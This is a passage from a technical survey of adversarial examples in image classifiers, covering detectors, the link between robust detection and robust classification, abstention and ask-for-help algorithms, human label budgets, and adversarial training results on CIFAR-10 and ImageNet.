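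Their first attempt to defeat this detector failed because it still caught 60% of the attacks. After looking into why, they redesigned the attack and succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, dropout would have looked like a fairly strong defence. So when a defence survives an adaptive attack, the attack may have been poorly designed.

They concluded that no known intrinsic property separates adversarial examples from normal pictures. They also recommended that anyone proposing a detector test it against a strong attacker who knows how it works, evaluate it on more than images of handwritten digits, and report false alarms as well as correct detections.

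### Consulting several networks

Developers could also run several networks and distrust any input the networks disagree on, which again requires no attack examples. This works only if an input that fools one network usually doesn't fool the others.

In the *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether images that fool one network also fool another. They evolved images to fool GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, and gave them to AlexNet, which has a different design. AlexNet gave the same label to only 20.7% of them, so flagging images on which the two networks disagree would have caught about four in five. Two networks with the same design but different random starting weights gave matching labels to 64% of the images, and for 6% both gave the same label with at least 99% confidence.

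But Nguyen and colleagues had evolved these images against only one network. They also evolved images against three networks of different designs, using the average of the three confidences, and that average still reached at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes. An average of 90% requires each network to give the class at least 70% confidence. All three networks therefore agreed on the answer for those 231 classes, and a disagreement rule would have accepted the images.

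### Why a robust detector implies a robust classifier

Researchers had often turned to detection because it seemed easier than classifying attacked pictures correctly. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proved that anyone with a detector that withstands all changes up to some size can use it to build a classifier that withstands all changes up to half that size.

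The proof requires a precise definition of robustness. Here a "detector" means a classifier that can also reject an input. Let $x$ be a normal picture and $d$ a distance between pictures. The detector is robust on $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and if it either correctly labels or rejects every altered picture within distance $\epsilon$. The first condition rules out a detector that rejects everything. An ordinary classifier cannot reject, so to be robust it must correctly label every picture within that distance.

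Suppose an attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$, producing $\hat{x}$. The new classifier receives only $\hat{x}$ and proceeds as follows:

1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If the detector accepts the picture, output its label.
2. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, search all pictures within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that it accepts. Call this picture $x'$ and output the detector's label for it.
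3. If there is no such picture, output a random label.

If the detector is robust on $x$, this procedure always gives the correct label. In step 1, $\hat{x}$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$, so the detector either rejects it or labels it correctly. In step 2, the search must find something, because the original picture $x$ lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different picture $x'$ instead, but the triangle inequality limits how far $x'$ can be from the original:

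$$d(x,x') \;\le\; d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

So $x'$ is also within the range where the detector either rejects a picture or labels it correctly. Since the detector accepted $x'$, it labeled $x'$ correctly. The classifier never reaches step 3, and it is robust on every picture where the detector was robust.

Suppose the pictures lie on a line, with the original at 0, and the detector is robust up to distance 8. An attacker moves the picture to 4, and the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches every picture from 0 to 8. The detector may reject many of these, but any it accepts will have the correct label, and it certainly accepts the one at 0.

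The result also connects noticing an error with finding the right answer, two of the steps in learning from a failure. For small alterations, someone with a detector that never missed an attack could also use it to find the right answer, at least given unlimited computing time.

The construction also works in reverse. Given a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$, a detector can reject any picture if the classifier gives a different label to another picture within $\epsilon/2$ of it. If an attacker has moved a picture by up to $\epsilon$, the point halfway between the original and the altered version is within $\epsilon/2$ of both. The classifier labels this point correctly, so the detector will accept the altered picture only if its label is also correct. This rule may make the detector reject more normal pictures.

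#### What published detectors implied

Tramèr illustrates the result with two made-up claims about CIFAR-10. Defence A is a classifier that labels 90% of pictures correctly even when an attacker can change every pixel by up to 4/255 of its range. Defence B can reject inputs and is robust on 90% of pictures for changes of up to 8/255. With $\epsilon = 8/255$, the construction turns defence B into a classifier as robust as defence A, so both claims deserve the same doubt. Experts would have doubted defence A, because the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at 4/255 at the time. They might have found defence B more plausible, because detection was thought to be easier.

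He then applied this test to 14 published detectors. Many papers did not report robustness as he defines it, so he estimated it from other figures. For example, one CIFAR-10 detector had a classification error of 5%, missed up to 19% of attacks and falsely flagged up to 20% of normal pictures. Together, these failures could affect at most 44% of pictures, so the figures implied robustness on at least 56%. The best classifier known was robust on only 10% at half the distance.

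The robustness claimed for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than the best one known, usually by a wide margin. For the Mahalanobis detector, the implied classifier had a robust accuracy of 81%, compared with 59% for the best known. Another detector was claimed to be robust on at least 74% of handwritten digits, even against changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. Changes that large would let an attacker reduce the detector's accuracy to chance.

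These comparisons do not prove the claims false, since a detector might have contained an unnoticed breakthrough in classification. Tramèr considered this unlikely, partly because many of the detectors were simple statistical tests. Most of the papers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks but treated the results as if they applied to all attacks. Carlini and Wagner, and later Tramèr and colleagues in a 2020 study of adaptive attacks, broke many of the detectors completely.

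#### Limits of the theorem

The search in step 2 is impractical for a neural network because finding an accepted picture nearby can be intractable. The theorem therefore does not rule out a practical detector existing while every equally robust classifier is too slow to use. Tramèr argues against this possibility on empirical grounds. The construction needs no more training data than the detector did, and the evidence suggested that robust classifiers were limited by a shortage of data rather than computing power. On CIFAR-10, for instance, classifiers could already be made fully robust on their training pictures but not on new ones.

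The factor of two also leaves detection with an advantage. Among defences with proven robustness, a classifier reached 39% at a perturbation size of 4/255 and a detector reached 37% at 8/255, almost exactly as the theorem predicts.

The proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Researchers usually measure an adversarial patch, such as a sticker placed in the scene, by the number of adjoining pixels it covers, and this measure does not obey the inequality. The theorem's definition of robustness also assumes that an attacker starts with a normal picture that has a correct label and can change it only by a limited amount. A fooling image made from scratch has no original picture or correct label, so the theorem neither rules out a good detector for such images nor helps anyone build one.

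### Watching a series of queries

Detectors can also use information beyond a single input. An attacker who cannot see a network's weights often has to send it many slightly different versions of a picture and study the answers. When the network returns only a class label, this can take tens of thousands of queries. A stateful detector stores earlier queries and looks for this pattern, so it may detect an attack before the attacker has found an input that fools the network.

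An early version compared queries only within each user account, so an attacker could evade it by using several accounts. Blacklight, a later system, computes short fingerprints from parts of each picture and compares them with stored fingerprints from all users. But innocent users also send similar pictures, such as frames from a surveillance camera, which may differ very little.

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, tried to reduce these false alarms. Their detector first picks out groups of similar queries, then examines how the network's class probabilities change from one query to the next. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, which leaves a pattern in these changes. The researchers expected no such pattern in ordinary video frames. Because the second check removes false alarms, the first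 can be more sensitive.

They also found a weakness in how such systems measure similarity. Comparing pictures thoroughly is slow, so the systems use quick approximations, and an attacker can look for similar pictures that score as different under the approximation. They demonstrated this against Blacklight. Their own detector makes its comparison partly random and keeps the random choices secret.

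Lee, Fang and Chang report that, on sequences mixing innocent and malicious queries, their detector caught up to 100% of attack sequences with at most 6% false alarms, compared with 97% and 42% for earlier systems. They also report that it withstood OARS, an adaptive attack that adds random changes to its queries to make them look less alike. OARS came from earlier work on similarity-based detectors, so it is a less direct test of the new check on patterns over time.

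Stateful detection depends on the attacker experimenting on the protected network. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, attackers without access to a network's weights succeeded by preparing their pictures on a substitute network, and such an attacker may need to query the real one only once. Stateful detection also doesn't detect a single unusual photograph that happens to mislead the classifier.

### Testing whole batches

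Even if no single fooling input looks suspicious, a batch of them may differ statistically from normal data. One of the ten detectors in the 2017 retests used this idea, but it could not distinguish 100 attacked digits from normal ones, or even 10,000 attacked CIFAR-10 pictures from normal pictures.

Earlier tests mainly compared the average position of the two groups in a feature space. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead compares how widely each group's features are spread and how much they change when random noise is added to each picture. It needs a reference set of normal pictures but no examples of attacks.

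To decide whether a difference is large enough for an alarm, USAD mixes the reference pictures with the new batch, divides them at random into two groups many times, and measures the difference between the groups each time. It raises an alarm if the real difference is larger than 95% of these random ones. If the new inputs come from the same source as the reference pictures, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% per batch.

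On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 4/255 per pixel, USAD detected practically every batch of ten pictures altered by a standard attack, whereas an earlier batch test detected 29%. Zhou and colleagues then designed an adaptive attack to fool the classifier while keeping USAD's measurements close to normal. Detection fell to 82% for batches of ten, but was 99.8% for batches of 20 and practically 100% for batches of 30 or more. The attacker could easily disguise the spread of the features, which detected only 19% of the adaptive batches of ten when used alone.

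These batches consisted entirely of attacked pictures. In a test with the standard attack and batches of 50, USAD raised an alarm for 90% of batches when 20 pictures were attacked, but for only 35% when 10 were. An attacker who needs only one success can hide an attack among normal queries, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that detecting smaller proportions of attacks requires larger batches. An alarm doesn't identify which pictures were altered. Zhou and colleagues suggest using it to switch on other defences or to send the inputs to a person.

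The test determines only whether a batch differs from the reference pictures, so either an attack or a harmless distribution shift can trigger an alarm. A system meant to learn from its failures should respond differently to each, because adapting to new conditions may be useful but adapting to an attacker's inputs may be harmful.

### Recent detectors for single inputs

Other recent proposals judge each input separately and use only normal pictures for training. Mizrahi and colleagues attached small networks to the inner layers of a classifier without changing the classifier's weights. They trained these networks, which they call U-CAN, to place pictures of the same class close together and pictures of different classes far apart, so that a slightly altered picture would stand out more. An existing detector then uses the resulting features.

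The tests of U-CAN covered three image collections, three types of network and four standard attacks. Its F1 score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real. With pixel changes of up to 8/255, adding U-CAN to one existing detector raised the detector's average F1 from 78% to 95% against PGD, a common attack that alters an image in many small steps. Against AutoAttack, a collection of several attacks, the score rose from 78% to 86%. A detector that flags everything scores 67% when half of the inputs are attacks.

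These scores are probably higher than the detector would achieve in use. Mizrahi and colleagues reported the threshold that gave the best F1 for each combination of attack, network and dataset, but a deployed detector has to use a threshold chosen before the attack arrives. They also reported no attack designed to evade the detector, so their results apply to an attacker who doesn't know it is there.

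*KoALA* (Li and Shoukry, 2025) instead compares a picture's features with the average features of each class in two ways. One is sensitive to small changes spread over many features, and the other to large changes in a few. Each comparison picks the closest class, and the detector raises an alarm if the picks differ. The idea is that an attacker who can change the features only by a limited amount can't make both kinds of change at once.

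Li and Shoukry proved that this works if both comparisons give the right answer for the unaltered picture, the attack changes the features by only a limited amount, and the averages of the true class and the attacker's chosen class are far enough apart. Under these conditions, no attack can make both comparisons favour the attacker's class, even if the attacker knows the detector.

In tests with PGD attacks at 2/255, 3,345 of 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures met the guarantee's conditions, and the detector caught every attack on them without a false alarm. It caught only 42% of attacks on the remaining pictures. With CLIP, a large network that links images and text, only 510 of 5,000 pictures from a 200-class collection met the conditions. The main experiments used standard attacks and did not separately test one designed to evade the detector, so there is little evidence of how well it would resist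 such an attack outside the guarantee.

After deployment, it is also hard to tell whether the guarantee applies to a particular input, because two of the conditions refer to the picture's true class, which is unknown.

Results against standard attacks can also vary greatly between studies. In Li and Shoukry's comparison, feature squeezing caught every PGD attack on a CIFAR-10 network but only 5% of those made by the fast gradient sign method, the one-step attack that made a network classify a panda as a gibbon. Mizrahi and colleagues gave feature squeezing an F1 of about 76% against the same method on another CIFAR-10 network, a score it could not have reached by catching only 5% of the attacks. Their attacks changed pixels by up to four times as much, and they had chosen the detection threshold to suit the attack. A high score against a standard attack may therefore be a poor guide to how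 the same detector will perform on another network or at another attack strength, even when no attacker is trying to evade it.

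## Withholding an answer and asking for the right one

No detector that learns only from familiar data can guarantee to catch every kind of unfamiliar input. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, proved that a system can still keep its error rate low on any inputs, including ones an attacker has chosen, provided it can abstain and can examine a whole batch of unlabelled inputs before deciding which to answer.

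Judging inputs in batches matters because an attacker who finds one input that the network gets wrong can send it thousands of times. A system that judges inputs one by one will accept every copy if it accepted the first. In a batch, the copies form a dense cluster where there are few or no training examples.

### Rejecting part of a batch

The algorithm, called Rejectron, chooses between two classes, "yes" and "no", using a fixed collection of possible rules. It works as follows:

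1. Pick a rule that classifies every training example correctly.
2. Look for another rule in the collection that also fits every training example but disagrees with the first on more than a chosen share of the new inputs, say 1%.
3. Reject every input on which the two rules disagree, and repeat the search on the remaining inputs until it finds no such rule.

Suppose the inputs are numbers, and each possible rule answers "yes" inside one interval and "no" outside it. The training examples are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, all labelled "no". The first rule answers "no" to everything in that range. Of 1,000 new inputs, 300 lie between 4.2 and 4.4. The rule "yes between 4.1 and 4.5" fits the training examples equally well but disagrees with the first rule about those 300 inputs, so Rejectron rejects them. A single input at 7.5 is just as uncertain, but accepting it risks only one error in 1,000.

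Few errors remain when the algorithm stops. Suppose it had accepted inputs that the first rule gets wrong, and these made up more than 1% of the new inputs. The true rule is in the collection, fits the training examples, and disagrees with the first rule on exactly those inputs. The search would therefore have found a rule that disagrees on more than 1%, and the algorithm would not have stopped. This holds wherever the inputs came from, even if the attacker knows the training data, the first rule and the algorithm.

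Rejectron also rarely rejects genuine inputs, meaning those from the same source as the training data. It never rejects a training example, so it is unlikely to reject many new inputs from that source, provided the collection of rules is not too flexible. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. For intervals it is two, because an interval can include both, either or neither of two points, but it cannot include the outer two of three points without the middle one.

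For VC dimension $d$, with $n$ labelled training examples and $n$ new inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues give this bound:

$$\epsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, Rejectron accepts and misclassifies at most a share $\epsilon^*$ of the new inputs, and rejects at most the same share of genuine ones. If $d$ is 10 and $\delta$ is 1%, the bound is 5.9% for 100,000 examples and 2.0% for a million. Ten times as much data reduces the bound to about a third, whereas in ordinary learning, where training and test data share a source, it would reduce the corresponding bound to about a tenth. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid this slower improvement for every collection of rules.

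The theorem does not limit how many inputs the system rejects in total. If every new input comes from an unfamiliar source, Rejectron may reject them all. The theorem also assumes that the right answer for a given input stays the same after training, and that one of the possible rules gives the right answer every time. If even the best rule is wrong 2% of the time, in some cases no algorithm can keep both the error rate and the rejection rate for genuine inputs below 5%.

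Goldwasser and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten letters. They made 3,000 copies of each letter that a classifier had misread, slightly changing one pixel in each copy. *SelectiveNet*, which learns to reject inputs but judges each one alone, had an error rate of 77% in this test, compared with 0.8% when the unfamiliar inputs were capital letters. A much simpler version of Rejectron, which trains a second model to tell the new batch from the training data, could keep errors low in both tests while rejecting few genuine letters. This version lacks the full algorithm's guarantee and needed a suitable threshold to work well.

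### Answering one input at a time

Many systems have to respond to each input before later ones arrive. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a sequence in which most inputs may come from a fixed source, but an attacker can insert any input at any point. The system either answers or abstains, and then receives the correct label. It is penalized for wrong answers and for abstaining on genuine inputs, but not for abstaining on inserted ones.

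Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for every number above some unknown threshold and "no" below it. If the system had to answer every time, an attacker could keep choosing numbers closer to the threshold and cause errors indefinitely. But once the system has learned that 0.4 is a "no" and 0.6 is a "yes", it can abstain between them and answer everything else without error. Each genuine input that falls in the gap narrows it, so such abstentions become rarer. Among a million inputs, the system abstains on at most about 28 genuine ones on average.

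For more complicated rules, a system that abstains whenever it is uncertain can abstain far too often. Goel and colleagues therefore let the system make some mistakes, provided it learns a lot from each. For each new input, their algorithm calculates how much uncertainty about the true rule would remain if the label were "yes" and if it were "no". It abstains if at least 60% would remain in both cases. Otherwise it gives the answer that would leave more uncertainty, so a mistake always removes at least 40% of the uncertainty.

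If the algorithm is given the distribution of genuine inputs, it makes at most $d^2 \log T$ mistakes on average over $T$ inputs and abstains on at most $6d$ genuine ones, where $d$ is the VC dimension. For a VC dimension of 10 and a million inputs, that is at most about 1,400 mistakes and 60 abstentions on genuine inputs, however many inputs the attacker inserts. When the distribution is unknown, Goel and colleagues have results only for a few simple collections of rules, and those bounds grow roughly with the square root of the number of inputs. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) later studied the unknown-distribution case, which is harder.

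The guarantee for a known distribution requires the true label after every answer, but not after an abstention. In practice, people often check only the cases that the system passes to them, so it gets labels when it abstains but not when it answers.

### Asking before an irreversible mistake

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) assumes that the system learns the right answer only when it asks, and that a single mistake can be irreparable, as with a surgical robot. A low average error rate is then not enough, because a system with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding it for 1,000 steps.

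In Plaut and colleagues' model, the system can either act or ask a mentor, who shows what they would do. The aim is for the system to be almost as safe as the mentor over the whole period while asking less and less often. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, and that the possible loss of safety grows in proportion to the distance between the two situations.

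Even with this assumption, they proved that the aim is impossible in general. The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections, each with an independently chosen safe action. If the system asks about only a small fraction of its inputs, it gets no help in most sections and has to guess there. Each wrong guess adds a little risk, and over a long period these risks make catastrophe nearly certain, whereas the mentor would have avoided it completely.

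The aim becomes achievable if the mentor's behaviour follows a rule from a known collection of limited complexity. The algorithm weights each possible rule and lowers the weight of any that disagree with the mentor. It sometimes asks for help at random, which limits how many mistakes it makes. It also asks when the current input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor chose the action the algorithm is about to take, which limits how dangerous each mistake can be. As the number of inputs grows, its added risk compared with the mentor and the share of inputs on which it asks for help both fall towards zero.

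Applied to images, the distance rule might catch the panda that a network confidently labels "gibbon". However confident the network is, the system would ask for help unless the mentor had already labelled a similar picture "gibbon".

### Why the bounds don't carry over to deep networks

Deep networks can represent an enormous variety of rules, and these theorems are useful only when the variety is limited. For a collection of rules with a VC dimension of one million, Rejectron's bound with ImageNet's 1.3 million training photographs would be over 500%, which guarantees nothing. The algorithm would also work badly because a very flexible network can fit the training data in many ways that disagree on other inputs, so Rejectron could reject almost any new input.

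The algorithms also need calculations that are unrealistic for a large network. Rejectron must find the rule with the fewest errors on a set of examples, but network training adjusts the weights in small steps and may not find the best ones. Goel and colleagues' algorithm must track every rule still consistent with the labels, and its most general guarantee requires knowing the distribution of genuine inputs.

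The main obstacle for Plaut and colleagues' algorithm is the number of values in each input. Their bound on the additional risk contains the factor $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, where $T$ is the number of inputs and $n$ is now the number of values in each. After a million inputs, this factor has fallen to 0.01 if each input is a single number, but only to 0.52 if each consists of ten numbers. For the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture, it is still 0.998. The bound on how often the system asks weakens in the same way. With so many values, almost every new photograph is far from all the earlier ones, so the system would have to ask nearly every time.

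A developer could measure distance using a network's features instead of its pixels, or use an OOD detector's score in place of distance, as Plaut and colleagues suggest. The guarantee would then depend on whether inputs that are similar by the new measure call for the same action. Inputs with similar features often call for different actions. For example, a network trained on cats but not dogs can give both almost the same features.

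### Adding new classes with a person's help

Practical systems use the same basic cycle without the guarantees. *Into the Unknown* (Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger, 2021) presents one that detects pictures of new classes, asks an authority such as a person for the label, and retrains a network to recognise those classes.

A monitor compares each picture's features with those of training pictures from the class that the network has predicted. It first sorts the training pictures of each class into clusters. For each cluster it records the average $c_i$ of every feature and the largest deviation $r_i$ from that average. A new picture with features $p_i$ has the distance

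$$\max_i \frac{|c_i-p_i|}{r_i}$$

from the cluster, and the monitor uses the nearest cluster of the predicted class. At first it raises an alarm whenever the distance is above 1. For example, if a feature averages 4 in the cluster and never deviates by more than 2, a picture with a value of 7 has a distance of at least 1.5.

If the person confirms the network's answer, the alarm was false. When fewer than 90% of alarms are real, the monitor raises its threshold for the class concerned. If the picture belongs to a new class, the system stores it with its label. Once it has enough examples (about 300 per class for handwritten digits), it replaces the network's output layer with a larger one and retrains.

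Lukina and colleagues tested this on five image collections. The initial network was trained on about half of the classes, and the system could request labels for 5% of the training images, or 10% for EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits.

| Data | Classes known at first | Classes known at the end | Alarms that were real | Accuracy after adapting | Accuracy if trained on all classes from the start |
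|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 5 of 10 | 10 | 81% | 97% | 99% |
| Fashion items | 5 of 10 | 9 | 74% | 79% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 of 10 | 10 | 75% | 54% | 79% |
| Traffic signs | 22 of 43 | 37 | 67% | 87% | 88% |
| EMNIST | 24 of 47 | 42 | 81% | 71% | 86% |

They did not report the initial networks' accuracy on all the classes together, but this is easy to estimate when the classes are about the same size. On MNIST, the initial network was 99% accurate on the five digits it was trained on and necessarily wrong on the others, so its overall accuracy was about 50% and the system gained about 47 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives an increase from about 42% to 54%, which is much less impressive given that the network had been 83% accurate on its original five classes.

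The new monitor had the highest share of real alarms on four of the five collections. On traffic signs, a simple rule that flagged any answer with less than 90% confidence did better, with 75% of its alarms real compared with 67% of the monitor's. The large number of new classes in the tests raised all these figures. Flagging digits at random produced alarms that were real 48% of the time, and that share would be far lower if new classes were rare.

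The experiments also assumed an authority who is always right and answers immediately. Lukina and colleagues intended the retrained network to help the monitor keep up with new classes, not to replace the original network. Their results therefore show that the cycle can teach a network new classes, but not that it is safe to deploy the new weights automatically.

### When to spend a label

Sometimes the classes stay the same but the pictures change, for instance because of fog or a different camera. Test-time adaptation can adjust a network using only the unlabelled pictures, but small errors may build up over time. A few correct labels can help prevent this. Earlier methods asked for at least one label in every batch of pictures, so the number of labels needed rose steadily with use. In *WISE-ATTA*, Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer (2026) asked which batches would benefit most from a label.

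Their method counts how many pictures in a batch the network classifies with fairly high certainty. It requests a label if this number is high compared with recent batches, and it adjusts how selective it is to stay within its budget. It asks when the network is doing comparatively well, on the reasoning that a single correction is more useful once the network has roughly adjusted to the new conditions than when its answers are unreliable.

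From the chosen batch, the method requests a label for the picture whose class probabilities differ most from those given by a slowly updated average of the network's recent versions. A large difference means the network's answer for this picture is still changing. The method then uses the label to update only the final layer, because updating deeper layers from one example often made the results worse.

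Huzaifa and colleagues tested the method on a continuous stream of ImageNet pictures with 15 types of corruption, in batches of 64:

| Method | Labels per batch | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| ETA, the best method tested without labels | 0 | 56.9% |
| EATTA | 1 | 54.6% |
| HILTTA | 3 | 53.7% |
| WISE-ATTA | 1 | 53.3% |
| WISE-ATTA | 0.5 | 54.2% |

With half a label per batch, a person labels one picture in 128. Spreading the same number of labels evenly over time gave an error of 54.9%, 0.7 percentage points higher than with better timing. On sketches, artistic pictures and unusually difficult photographs, better timing reduced the average error by 0.3 points for one network and 0.9 for another. These gains are modest, and having a few labels at all can matter much more. For a transformer classifying sketches, one label for every five batches reduced the error from 66.8% to 59.1%.

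These results assume that the label arrives at once. When Huzaifa and colleagues delayed the labels, the transformer's error on sketches rose from 58.0% with no delay to 67.9% with a delay of 50 batches and 93.0% with a delay of 200. Labels that came 50 batches late were no better than no labels. The error of another network, ResNet-50, rose only from 64.6% to 66.2% on the same sketches. A correct label can do harm if the network has changed a lot since requesting it, so a system that updates continuously may need to discard late answers or save them for retraining.

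### What one reviewer can cover

Sensors or later events can sometimes supply labels, but many systems depend on people, whose time is limited. Suppose a classifier processes 100,000 inputs a day and gets 2% of them wrong, which makes 2,000 errors. Suppose also that a reviewer takes 30 seconds per input and spends six hours a day on the task. The reviewer can then check 720 inputs. The share of errors they find is

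$$\frac{\text{inputs reviewed} \times \text{share of alarms that are real}}{\text{total errors}}$$

as long as there are enough alarms to fill the day. The result depends heavily on the quality of the alarms:

| Alarms that are real | Errors found per day | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 101 | 5% |
| 67% | 482 | 24% |
| 81% | 583 | 29% |

The first row uses the detector from the earlier example, which catches 80% of errors and flags 10% of correct answers. It would raise 11,400 alarms a day, and checking them all would take 16 reviewers. With only one reviewer, the system would have to withhold more than 10,000 flagged answers a day or give them unchecked.

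The other two rows use the lowest and highest figures that Lukina and colleagues reported for their monitor, in tests where about half of the classes were new. Those figures would be much harder to match when only 2% of answers are wrong. For the detector to reach 81%, no more than 137 of the 720 inputs that the reviewer checks could have correct answers, out of 98,000 correct answers that day.

Better alarms also let the network learn sooner. If a new class causes a tenth of all errors and the network needs 300 examples of it, collecting them would take about a month in the first case and five days in the last.

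A reviewer who checks only flagged inputs will never find the errors that the detector misses. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm also requests answers for some randomly chosen inputs, and a reviewer could likewise check some at random. With the detector from the first row, about 400 errors a day remain among 88,600 unflagged answers. If the reviewer used 100 of the 720 daily checks for a random sample of the unflagged answers, they would find about one missed error every two days. That is too few to teach the network much, but over a month it could be enough to notice that the number of missed errors had doubled.

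## Retraining a network on the inputs that fooled it

After people label the inputs that a network got wrong, they can add those inputs to the training data and retrain the network. A fooling image belongs to none of the existing classes, so the network also needs a new class for such images. Nguyen and colleagues tried this with images they had evolved to fool a network, then attacked the retrained network in the same way.

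### Fooling images as an extra class

The experiment repeated one cycle:

1. Train a network on an ordinary collection, such as the MNIST digits.
2. Evolve images that the network assigns to its classes with high confidence.
3. Add a sample of these images to the training data under a new class for fooling images.
4. Train a new network on the enlarged collection and evolve new images against it.

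The images came from a generator that computes each pixel's colour from its position. Evolution changes the generator's formula instead of individual pixels, so the images tend to have symmetry and repeated patterns.

For the digits, the first retraining added 6,000 fooling images, about as many as there are images of each digit, and later ones added 1,000 each. Nguyen and colleagues trained fifteen networks in all, including the original. The original network classified new fooling images with a median confidence of 99.99%. The fifteenth did so with a median confidence of 99.15%, even though fooling images made up about a quarter of its training data. The median fell to 73% for the fourth network and 76% for the seventh, but rose above 97% again for the fifth and eighth.

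The networks had nevertheless learned to recognise the kinds of images they trained on. The *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* gives each network's error rate on held-back digits alone, and on held-back digits and fooling images together. The difference in the number of errors implies that the fifteenth network misclassified only about two of 2,300 fooling images from earlier rounds, though the next attack still succeeded. The network's error rate on the digits was 0.95%, almost the same as the original network's 0.94%.

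Retraining worked much better on ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 fooling images as a 1,001st class. They made this class about seven times as large as a typical one because retraining without the imbalance had not helped. The training took about ten days on one graphics processor. After one round, the network's median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%.

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the generator's patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits. They tested what the ImageNet network had learned by giving it 70 images from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolve pictures with the same kind of generator by choosing the ones they like. These pictures resembled real things, and the network had never trained on any like them. The network put 45 of the 70 (64%) in the new class.

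So the network had learned to recognise the generator's style. This helps against an attacker who keeps using the same generator, but it can also make the network reject a picture that people would recognise. Nguyen and colleagues also made fooling images by adjusting the pixels directly to raise the probability of a class, but they did not report whether the retrained network resisted those images.

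### Attacks generated during training

The digit networks could learn from new attacks only fourteen times, once per retraining. Adversarial training generates attacks against the current weights at every training step. It normally alters existing pictures rather than making fooling images from scratch, so the original labels still apply and the network needs no extra class.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the aim as

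$$\min_\theta \; E_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\right]$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights, $f_\theta$ for the network, $L$ for the loss and $\delta$ for the change to the picture. $S$ is the set of allowed changes, which here alter no pixel by more than 8/255 of its range. The inner part is a search for the allowed change that raises the current network's loss the most, and the outer part is a search for weights that keep the loss low under that change.

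Finding the worst possible change is impractical for a deep network, so training uses an approximation. One training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled pictures and add a small random change to each.
2. Compute the direction in which each pixel should move to raise the loss, and move it by 2/255 in that direction.
3. Cut back any total change that exceeds 8/255.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has made ten moves.
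5. Update the weights using the attacked pictures and the original labels.

For example, if a pixel has already changed by +7/255 and its next change is +2/255, the total would be +9/255, so step 3 reduces it to +8/255. Developers can also include the unaltered pictures in the loss to preserve accuracy on normal inputs. Because of the repeated attacks, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

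RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares the resulting networks. It uses the four attacks in AutoAttack and measures robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network still classifies correctly under attack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, surveyed the leaderboard in July 2026. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, for changes of up to 8/255, had risen a long way:

| Network | Accuracy on normal pictures | Robust accuracy |
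|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Early adversarial training (2018) | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Best on the leaderboard in late 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| Best in the 2026 survey | 93.6% | 75.3% |

Even the best network therefore fails on about a quarter of the pictures under attack. It also makes about thirteen times as many errors on normal CIFAR-10 pictures as the most accurate network without adversarial training, which gets 99.5% of them right. Part of this gap comes from differences in network design. When Bunzel compared each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the robust networks were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100.

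The latest improvement came from modifying an adversarially trained network rather than retraining it further. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) added an operation before each activation function. The operation replaces any feature close to its average over the training data with that average. Small variations around the average contribute little to correct answers, but an attacker can exploit them. The change raised robust accuracy from 73.7% to 75.3% and left accuracy on normal pictures nearly unchanged.

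The replacement also makes the network's response flat near the average, so attacks that follow gradients have no gradient to use there. AutoAttack includes attacks that need no gradients, but an attack designed for this operation would be a harder test. The *RobustBench* paper invites such adaptive attacks to discourage defences that work only against AutoAttack.

Bartoldson and colleagues examined whether more computing power could close the remaining gap. Their best network, trained on 300 million generated pictures, reached 74% robust accuracy. They extrapolated from networks of different sizes and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Matching human performance would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024.

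They also showed people the attacked pictures in a small study and estimated that people would label about 90% correctly. The attack had changed the rest so much that their original labels no longer fit. By this estimate, invalid test pictures accounted for about 10 of the 26 points by which their network fell short of 100%, and the other 16 were genuine errors.

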